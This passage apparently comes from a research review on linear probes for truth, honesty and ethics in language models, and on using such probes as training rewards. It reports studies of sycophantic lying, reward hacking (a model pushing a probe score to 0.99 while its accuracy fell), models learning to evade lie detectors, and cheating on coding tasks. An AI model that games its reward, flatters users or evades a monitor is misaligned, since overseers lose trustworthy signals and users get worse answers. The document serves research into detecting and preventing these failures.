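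The probes trained on the five kinds of statement did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model gave up its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt said "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the researchers counted a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. Transfer to sycophantic lying was better in the base versions of the models. In the 70B model, for instance, probes trained on the non-ethical statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it. Testing a probe on a base model may therefore overstate how well it works on the chat model made from it.

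Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets together, and it did well on all of them, which they take as evidence for a general truth direction. But their probe learned to treat a true statement as a lie when the prompt asks for dishonesty, whereas von Klinski and colleagues trained theirs to treat a true answer as honest whatever the instruction. Both groups got high scores, so a linear probe can apparently learn either definition. A high score on cases labelled like the training data therefore doesn't show that the definition was the right one.

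### Comparing two probes

To predict whether a probe would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared its weights **w**ₐ with the weights **w**ᵦ of a probe trained on the new domain. The ordinary cosine between the two predicted transfer only moderately well (*R*² = 0.56, where 1 is a perfect prediction). A version that takes account of how the activations vary in the new domain predicted it almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98):

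cos_Σ(**w**ₐ, **w**ᵦ) = **w**ₐᵀΣ**w**ᵦ / √(**w**ₐᵀΣ**w**ₐ · **w**ᵦᵀΣ**w**ᵦ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the good prediction is not very surprising.

The formula also explains why a designer has to choose the test data carefully. On the wallet and mockery cases, the scores of the first section's probes for ethics (*a* = 4, *b* = 0) and acceptability (*a* = 0, *b* = 4) have a correlation of 1, so the two probes look identical. When the clerk and the salesman are included, the correlation is 0. A designer can easily train a probe for each rival concept and compare its scores with those of the ethics probe, but this check is useful only if the test data include conflict cases.

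### Changing the character the model plays

A probe that reads the model's own judgement should give the same answer when the model plays someone who disagrees. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this for truth with ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each, they collected 120 claims that are false today but the person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these with 120 false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, any difference in the probe's output between them comes from the character rather than the facts.

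The researchers trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but barely raised the probe scores of the character's false beliefs, which ended at 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The model's behaviour was consistent with these scores. When challenged, it stood by 64.9% of the true statements the character would have accepted, but seldom by the character's false beliefs and almost never (0.5%) by the other false claims.

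Open Character Training, a deeper form of training, had more effect. It first trains a model to prefer replies that follow a written description of the character, then fine-tunes it on the character's reflections about itself. In Llama, it raised the scores of the false beliefs by 0.12, and the model stood by 62% of them. After such a shift, the probe alone can't show whether it was following the character all along or whether training changed the model's own view. The model's persistence in defending the claims makes a change in its own view more likely.

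The score of 0.43 should be interpreted with some caution because fine-tuning added only 0.05. These false beliefs already scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, far above the average false statement. The probe may respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds or how often people have written it, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. The probe does not simply detect what the character would endorse, because a direction trained to separate the two sets of false claims was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

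Their study also shows that a change of format can break a probe. They trained the probes on plain text and tested them on activations from text in a chat format. At layer 56 of Llama, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but performance at layers 24 to 30 was no better than chance.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed what the model had read instead of the character it played. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI assistants. One account said that users mostly want to help others, and another that they mostly want to exploit them. The researchers then applied a truth direction, fitted to the original model using facts about cities and translations. In each copy, it scored the account that copy was trained on as truer than the competing ones, and the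 result held when the researchers negated the claims. Because the accounts contradict one another, the direction can't be tracking truth in all the copies, and it tracks something closer to what each model has learned to accept. An ethics probe might similarly track the moral outlook of the documents the model was last trained on.

A designer could adapt the role-play test to ethics by having the model play a Victorian mill owner and testing the probe on practices he would have defended, such as child labour, and wrongs he would have condemned. If the probe's reading of child labour moves towards "right", the probe is probably following the character. If the reading does not change, the probe could still be tracking "what the default assistant would say" or "what people today approve of", because neither changes with the role.

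### Probes in persona coordinates

Characters can also help build a probe that depends less on the details of one dataset. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about what to disclose, under two versions of its instructions. The researchers averaged the activations at layer 14 to get one vector per character and found the directions along which these vectors varied most. They did the same for sycophancy with five flattering characters, five blunt ones and twelve questions.

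An ordinary probe on this model has 3,072 weights. Mahadik and Skapars instead described each test reply by its position along the first three persona directions and trained a probe on those three numbers. With so few weights, the probe is much less able to fit accidental features of its training set. They trained on each of ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and tested on the others. For most pairs of datasets, the three-number probe transferred better than the ordinary one, with the largest gains where the ordinary probe had transferred poorly. It sometimes did worse on the dataset it was trained on, as expected if it did not use cues specific to that dataset.

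Better transfer doesn't establish which concept the coordinates represent. The default assistant was close to the honest characters on the first direction, so a probe that uses this direction could be detecting assistant-like speech. For sycophancy, the flatterers and cheerleaders are warm and the critics are blunt, so tone is a rival explanation for every character in the set. Characters can also serve as conflict cases. A gentle doctor who tells patients the truth and a gruff mechanic who tells customers what they want to hear would help separate honesty from bluntness. For ethics, the clerk and the salesman could serve as characters in the same way.

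### Intervening on the direction

The tests so far show only that a probe's readings correlate with a concept. To find out whether the model uses what the probe detects, a researcher can change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected for the intended concept.

Steering with the direction is the most common method, but it often can't distinguish between similar candidate concepts. If the model's output depends on both ethics and acceptability, adding either vector makes the model more likely to label any act right, including the mockery. Removing a direction is more informative. In the two-vector model, with the vectors at right angles, removal makes some pairs of cases indistinguishable.

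| Pair | The two cases differ in | After removing the ethics direction | After removing the acceptability direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet and salesman | ethics | identical | still distinct |
| Wallet and clerk | acceptability | still distinct | identical |
| Wallet and mockery | both | still distinct | still distinct |

If removing a supposed ethics direction stops the model from distinguishing the wallet case from the salesman case, but it can still distinguish the wallet case from the clerk case, the direction behaves as an ethics direction should. The contrast will be weaker in a real model because the concept vectors overlap. If the ethics and acceptability vectors have a cosine of 0.6, removing the ethics direction also shortens the acceptability vector by a fifth. The model may also store ethics in a second place, so a removal that changes nothing doesn't prove that the direction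 was wrong.

Many studies use random directions as a control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes finding a direction for correct answers with 200 questions from TruthfulQA and steering a model with it on the other 617. Accuracy was 9.1 percentage points higher with the strongest push towards "correct" than with the strongest push away from it. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. A direction that only made the model's answers more cautious might produce some of the same gain, and a comparison with random directions would not reveal this.

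A better control is a direction for the rival. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested two moral theories. Kantian ethics judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. For each theory, they subtracted a model's average activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to apply the theory. They steered three models of seven to nine billion parameters with the resulting vectors, and another model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory. If *Y*ₜ(**v**) is the score for theory *t* when the researchers steer with **v**, the specificity of the vector for *t* is

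*Y*ₜ(**v**ₜ) − *Y*ₜ(**v**_rival)

For example, replies might score 0.30 for Kantian reasoning without steering, 0.45 with the Kantian vector and 0.44 with the utilitarian one. The Kantian vector raises the score by 0.15, but its specificity is only 0.01 because the utilitarian vector raises the score almost as much.

The real results were much like this. Asking for a theory in the prompt raised its score and lowered the other theory's, but steering with either vector moved both scores in the same direction. In the main experiment, the average specificity was below 1/12, the smallest useful value, in every model and at every strength tested. Some pairs of vectors produced identical replies. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical theory, and the part that distinguished the theories made up only 5% to 8% of its squared length. Vectors for an optimistic and a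 pessimistic tone had separate effects, so the test can detect a difference when there is one. The main experiment used only eight moral situations, though results on 24 more were similar.

Vectors for "judge this ethically" and "judge this by what people would accept" might share just as much, since both instructions involve making a judgement. Subtracting one vector from the other would isolate the difference. However, Xu and Sun found that the direction separating their two theories recovered only about a tenth of the prompt's effect at the vectors' own scale.

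*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives a somewhat more encouraging result for moral steering. One of its two directions raised a Qwen model's measured preference by 1.11 on permissive cases framed in terms of rules and lowered it by 0.41 on those framed in terms of consequences. A direction that simply made the model more permissive should have moved both the same way, so the result rules out that explanation. However, a direction for the style of the question could still have both effects.

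A direction can also be good for reading a concept but poor for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type. Most domain-specific directions widened the gap, by an average of 0.05. The general truth direction, which had classified statements well in every domain, narrowed it by 0.07. Both changes are small, and the general direction may have done worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. But poor steering alone isn't enough reason to reject a direction that a designer needs only for reading.

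Even a successful intervention shows only that a direction affects the model's behaviour. Which concept the direction represents is still the researcher's interpretation, because steered or edited replies can't distinguish between concepts that predict the same change. For example, if "right" and "what a well-informed person would approve of" give the same verdict in every test case, removing the direction for either should have the same visible effect.

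### Four standards for belief, applied to values

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief. They treat each as a matter of degree and argue that none is enough alone. Relying only on accuracy led to the probes that failed on negation, while contrast-consistent search is based only on coherence. The table gives a possible counterpart of each standard for an ethics concept.

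| Standard | For beliefs about facts | Possible counterpart for ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer. | The readings are right on plain moral cases. |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and don't change when the sentence is rephrased. | Morally irrelevant details don't change the readings. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects. | The same way of reading works for medicine, business and family life. |
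| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write. | Changing the representation changes the model's advice and actions. |

Coherence may be more useful for values than its results with truth suggest. People's approval often depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as a salesman's manners. Suppose the designer rewrites the insurance case with a rude salesman and changes nothing else. An ethics probe should score the sale as equally wrong in both versions, while a probe for acceptability should score the rude version as worse. But this test requires deciding which details are irrelevant, which is partly a moral judgement.

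Herrmann and Levinstein adopt uniformity as a standard for practical reasons, since a representation that changes with every subject would be hard to use. They note some evidence that even truth is not represented uniformly. The standard may be too strict for ethics, because care, loyalty and fairness seem to have partly separate directions. A probe could also meet it by tracking general correctness rather than ethics, as the transfer from ethical statements to statements about triangles suggests.

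To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and checking whether it then recommends a newspaper for the rain. The moral version would push "selling the widower this insurance is wrong" towards "false" and check whether the model becomes more willing to write the sales pitch. Failure would have to be interpreted differently in the moral version, because a model can represent ethics accurately without acting on it, whereas a model that ignores what it represents as true will usually do worse at its tasks. Ngo gives the example of an alien who understands human happiness but doesn't care about it. A designer who plans to use the probe's reading as a reward can accept a model that doesn't yet act on the concept, since the reward is meant to make it do so.

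There is no agreed way to measure accuracy for values. Herrmann and Levinstein test accuracy only on settled questions and leave out claims such as "humans have free will". They warn that even on settled questions, properties such as "true and believed by most Westerners" fit the same data as truth. People agree on most settled moral questions, so popular approval fits nearly all of them. Cases like the salesman's are exceptions, but they do not rule out informed approval. On disputed questions, such as whether to sell the family house, the designer can check only whether the probe treats similar promises alike.

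## Using the selected concept as a reward

A probe can pass every test in the previous section and still fail as a reward. The tests measure how the probe scores a fixed set of replies, whereas reinforcement learning changes the replies to raise the score. If part of the score comes from a rival concept, training will produce more replies that score high on that concept, including conflict cases that were rare before.

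### A rival that is cheap to move

Suppose a probe's score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.9 on ethics and 0.1 on sounding agreeable. If the two vary independently and by the same amount in ordinary replies, the score's correlation with ethics is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.99. The probe would look like an excellent ethics probe on almost any test that uses such replies.

Now suppose a developer trains a model on the score. Let *x* be the amount by which training raises ethics and *y* the amount by which it raises agreeableness. Changing a model has a cost, partly because developers usually penalise it for drifting far from the original. Assume that the cost grows with the square of the change, and that a change in agreeableness costs a hundredth as much as an equal change in ethics. Learning a few warm phrases is much easier than learning to work out whether a widower needs insurance.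 Training then maximises

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* − ½*x*² − ½(*y*²/100)

The slope with respect to *x* is 0.9 − *x*, which is zero at *x* = 0.9. The slope with respect to *y* is 0.1 − *y*/100, which is zero at *y* = 10.

| Concept | Weight in the score | Change at the optimum | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.00 |

The rival concept accounts for 1.00 of the total gain of 1.81, or about 55%, despite its small weight. If each extra unit of agreeableness also causes 0.1 units of harm, for example because the replies leave out bad news, the replies end up slightly worse than before training (0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1), even though their score rose by 1.81.

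In general, if ethics has weight *a*, the rival has weight *b*, and moving the rival incurs 1/*k* of the penalty for moving ethics by the same amount, the rival's share of the gain is *kb*²/(*a*² + *kb*²). Halving the penalty on change doubles both movements but leaves this share the same. To cut the share to 10%, the designer would have to reduce the rival's weight from 0.1 to about 0.03. Real penalties won't be exactly quadratic, and the rival's share could be larger if ethics has a ceiling, because once a reply is as ethical as the model can make it, only the rival can raise the score further.

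### Reward misidentification

Researchers observed this kind of failure in reward models before they tried probes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reward models had learned from comparisons between pairs of attempts at a task. They defined reward misidentification as learning a reward that has low error on test data but leads to poor behaviour when a system optimises it. The table shows their results with about 52,000 comparisons per task.

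| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the robots had optimised the rewards successfully, but the rewards were wrong. In the feeding task, nearly every training attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so "the spoon is close to the mouth" and "the spoon is far towards the back of the head" agreed on almost all the data. The reward model learned the second, and the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

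A larger reward model didn't solve the problem. Tien and colleagues measured how far reward models of two sizes were from the true reward. The larger model was closer on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states that the robot reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). A designer who could measure the distance only on the training data would have chosen the worse reward. In one experiment, penalising the robot for leaving the training data made performance even worse, because the robot also exploited errors in the penalty.

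Reward models for language have faults similar to those seen with the simple robots. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

One of the robot results gives a reason to try probes. The scratching reward depended on several low-level measurements, such as force and position, and the reward model couldn't learn the right combination even with more data. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a ready-made feature for "the robot has scratched the itch". A language model's activations may already contain high-level features like this, so a small probe could use them instead of learning its own.

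### A probe for hallucinations as a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a selected concept as a reward. The intended concept was factual accuracy, and the aim was to make Gemma 3 12B hallucinate less, that is, present fewer false claims as fact. The idea is close to Byrnes's proposal to attach value to a concept that a system has already learned.

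The researchers got labels by having a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's claims with web search. They trained one pair of probes to find claims in Gemma's text and flag those that were probably false. For each flagged claim, Gemma had to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a response. A second pair of probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of whether the response was legible and on topic.

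The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of this reduction depended on running the probes after training as well. The model's own writing accounted for 10 percentage points, the corrections themselves for 13, and inserting them into the text for 35, because this made what the model wrote next more accurate. The full reduction also relied on generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. Running the probes over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

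During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read text from the model being trained. Afterwards, they also ran the probes on the trained model's own activations and found them about equally good at choosing successful corrections, so the probes still worked after training. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it wasn't evading the probes simply by saying less. The researchers caution that further optimisation could still lead the model to evade them.

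These results are encouraging, but Gemini supplied both the training labels and most of the evaluation, so little besides the researchers' manual checks can distinguish "true" from "what Gemini would accept after a web search." The problem would be worse for an ethics probe trained and evaluated with the same rater, since a web search can't settle most moral questions.

### A weak probe that worked and a strong one that failed

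Two other experiments suggest that a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. In the first, from *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write practice tasks for another model, the solver. A task counted as useful if the solver completed it in one to three of eight attempts. They trained probes to predict usefulness from a frozen model's activations, and rewarded valid tasks according to the probe's score.

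The probes for maths and coding tasks had a balanced accuracy of only 61% to 66%, where 50% is chance. Even so, the share of useful coding tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for one solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a larger one. Wolf and colleagues measured these gains by running the solvers, so they don't depend on the probe's scores. But the tasks became much less varied. For the smaller solver, the share about sorting, the most common topic, rose from 32% to 74%. The probe had apparently led the model to a narrow kind of task that scored well, though many of those tasks were useful.

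The second experiment comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project that has not been peer reviewed. A model with half a billion parameters had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, so a program could check every answer exactly. A linear probe recognised correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

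They then made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while true accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. The probe had learned partly from the style of correct solutions, which tended to contain phrases such as "step by step". After the second run, every reply contained at least three of the seven stylistic markers the researchers counted, compared with 15% of replies from a model trained on exact checks. One reply used the expected style but proposed making 25 with (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

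The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. One likely factor is the penalty for moving away from the original model, which Yeung and Ramaswamy set at least 50 times lower than Wolf and colleagues. When Wolf and colleagues weakened their penalty, the tasks became less varied, and at the lowest setting their maths run collapsed completely. This fits the worked example, in which a weaker penalty lets the rival move further.

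Both studies could compare the probe with an independent check. There may be no such check for ethics, and a designer who saw only the score of 0.99 would conclude that training had gone very well. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried multiplying the probe's score by the exact check, which prevented the failure because a wrong answer could receive at most a tenth of the full reward. A designer of an ethics reward could similarly use a narrow question with a checkable answer, such as whether a reply about a business plan mentions that the plan loses money. This would limit one form of flattery, but the model could still exploit the rest of the score.

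### Whether the probe stays valid

Training can wrongly raise a probe's score in two ways. The model can write text that scores high on a rival concept, as in the arithmetic experiment, or its activations can change so that the same text gets a higher score. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model prevents the second problem. The model being trained can still raise its score by writing text that expresses the rival concept, because the frozen copy processes that text.

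A fixed probe can also become outdated while the concept remains readable. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Nabi (2026) found that a common form of reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, but a new probe fitted to the trained model was as accurate as before. But refitting doesn't always work. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat. New probes for that kind of cheating still separated cheating code from honest code, while new probes for general deception did much worse. A designer who refits an ethics probe during training will need new labels, including labels for conflict cases taken from the model's latest replies.

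A changed reading is also hard to interpret. As with the models trained to play historical figures, a higher score for the salesman's reply could mean either that the probe has stopped working or that the model's judgement has changed.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector made models honest under some conditions and taught them to evade the detector under others. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that, for probes and other monitors that penalise unwanted behaviour, accuracy before training was a poor guide to success during training. Random errors did less harm than systematic ones, which training can exploit. Randomness helps only if it affects the monitor's verdicts directly. Tien and colleagues found that noise in the preferences used to train a reward model made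 misidentification worse, probably because the finished model's errors were systematic even though the noise was random.

### Acting on several candidates

A designer who can't tell which concept is right could keep several candidates. Methods that train predictors to disagree can supply them. The system then acts only when every candidate rates the action acceptable, or chooses the reply with the highest minimum score across the candidates. When the candidates disagree, it refers the decision to a person.

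If the intended concept *c*\* is one of the candidates, all scored on the same scale, the worst-case rule has a useful guarantee:

min(*c*₁(*r*), …, *c*ₖ(*r*)) ≤ *c*\*(*r*) for every reply *r*

A reply with a high minimum score must therefore score high on the intended concept. But this guarantee covers only the probe's measurement of that concept, which may partly reflect a rival concept.

In the worked example, a second probe could reduce such contamination. Suppose two probes each give ethics a weight of 0.9, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to agreeableness and the other gives it to confidence, which is just as easy to move. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, training has to raise both rival concepts. At the optimum, each rises by 5 instead of 10, and their share of the gain falls from 55% to 0.5/1.31, or about 38%. With ten probes, the share would be about 11% if each had a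 different rival, but it would stay at 55% if they all had the same one.

Wolf and colleagues used the lower of two probes' scores as the reward to make their coding tasks more varied. For the larger solver, the share of tasks on the most common topic fell from 67% to 54%, but the share of useful tasks also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%. Adding the second probe therefore removed about 38% of the improvement in useful tasks over the original model. For the smaller solver, it removed about 27%, and the share of tasks on the most common topic fell only from 74% to 69%. Both probes predicted the same kind of usefulness, so the experiment tests whether combining probes protects against one probe's quirks, rather than how to choose between different concepts.

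With different concepts, the main drawback is caution. Suppose four rivals each differ from the intended concept on 5% of requests, independently of one another. At least one differs on 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of requests, and the system has to ask about all of these. With 20 such rivals, it has to ask about 64%. The caution is also biased. If "sounds socially acceptable" is one of the candidates, it can block every act that is right but unpopular, such as the clerk's exposure of the fraud.

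Declining to reply whenever the candidates disagree can also be wrong. The nurse checking a prescription, for example, would get no answer. Asking a person is better if they can answer in time and judge by the intended concept. Each answer then labels a case where the candidates disagree, so the system can discard the candidates that got it wrong and ask less often.

The approach does not protect against the intended concept being missing from the candidates. Suppose the candidates are user intent, social desirability, rater approval and the assistant persona, but the designer wants ethics. A user asks for a friendly petition to move a noisy truck depot to a poorer district, where few residents will hear of the plan before the vote. The petition is what the user wants, it sounds pleasant, a rater would probably score it highly, and a typical assistant would write it. It therefore scores well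 on all four candidates, and the system writes it without asking, although someone who considered everyone affected might well judge it unethical. Training on the worst case would make such replies more common wherever they are easier to produce than ethical ones, because it rewards any reply that satisfies all the candidates, and none of them penalizes the harm.
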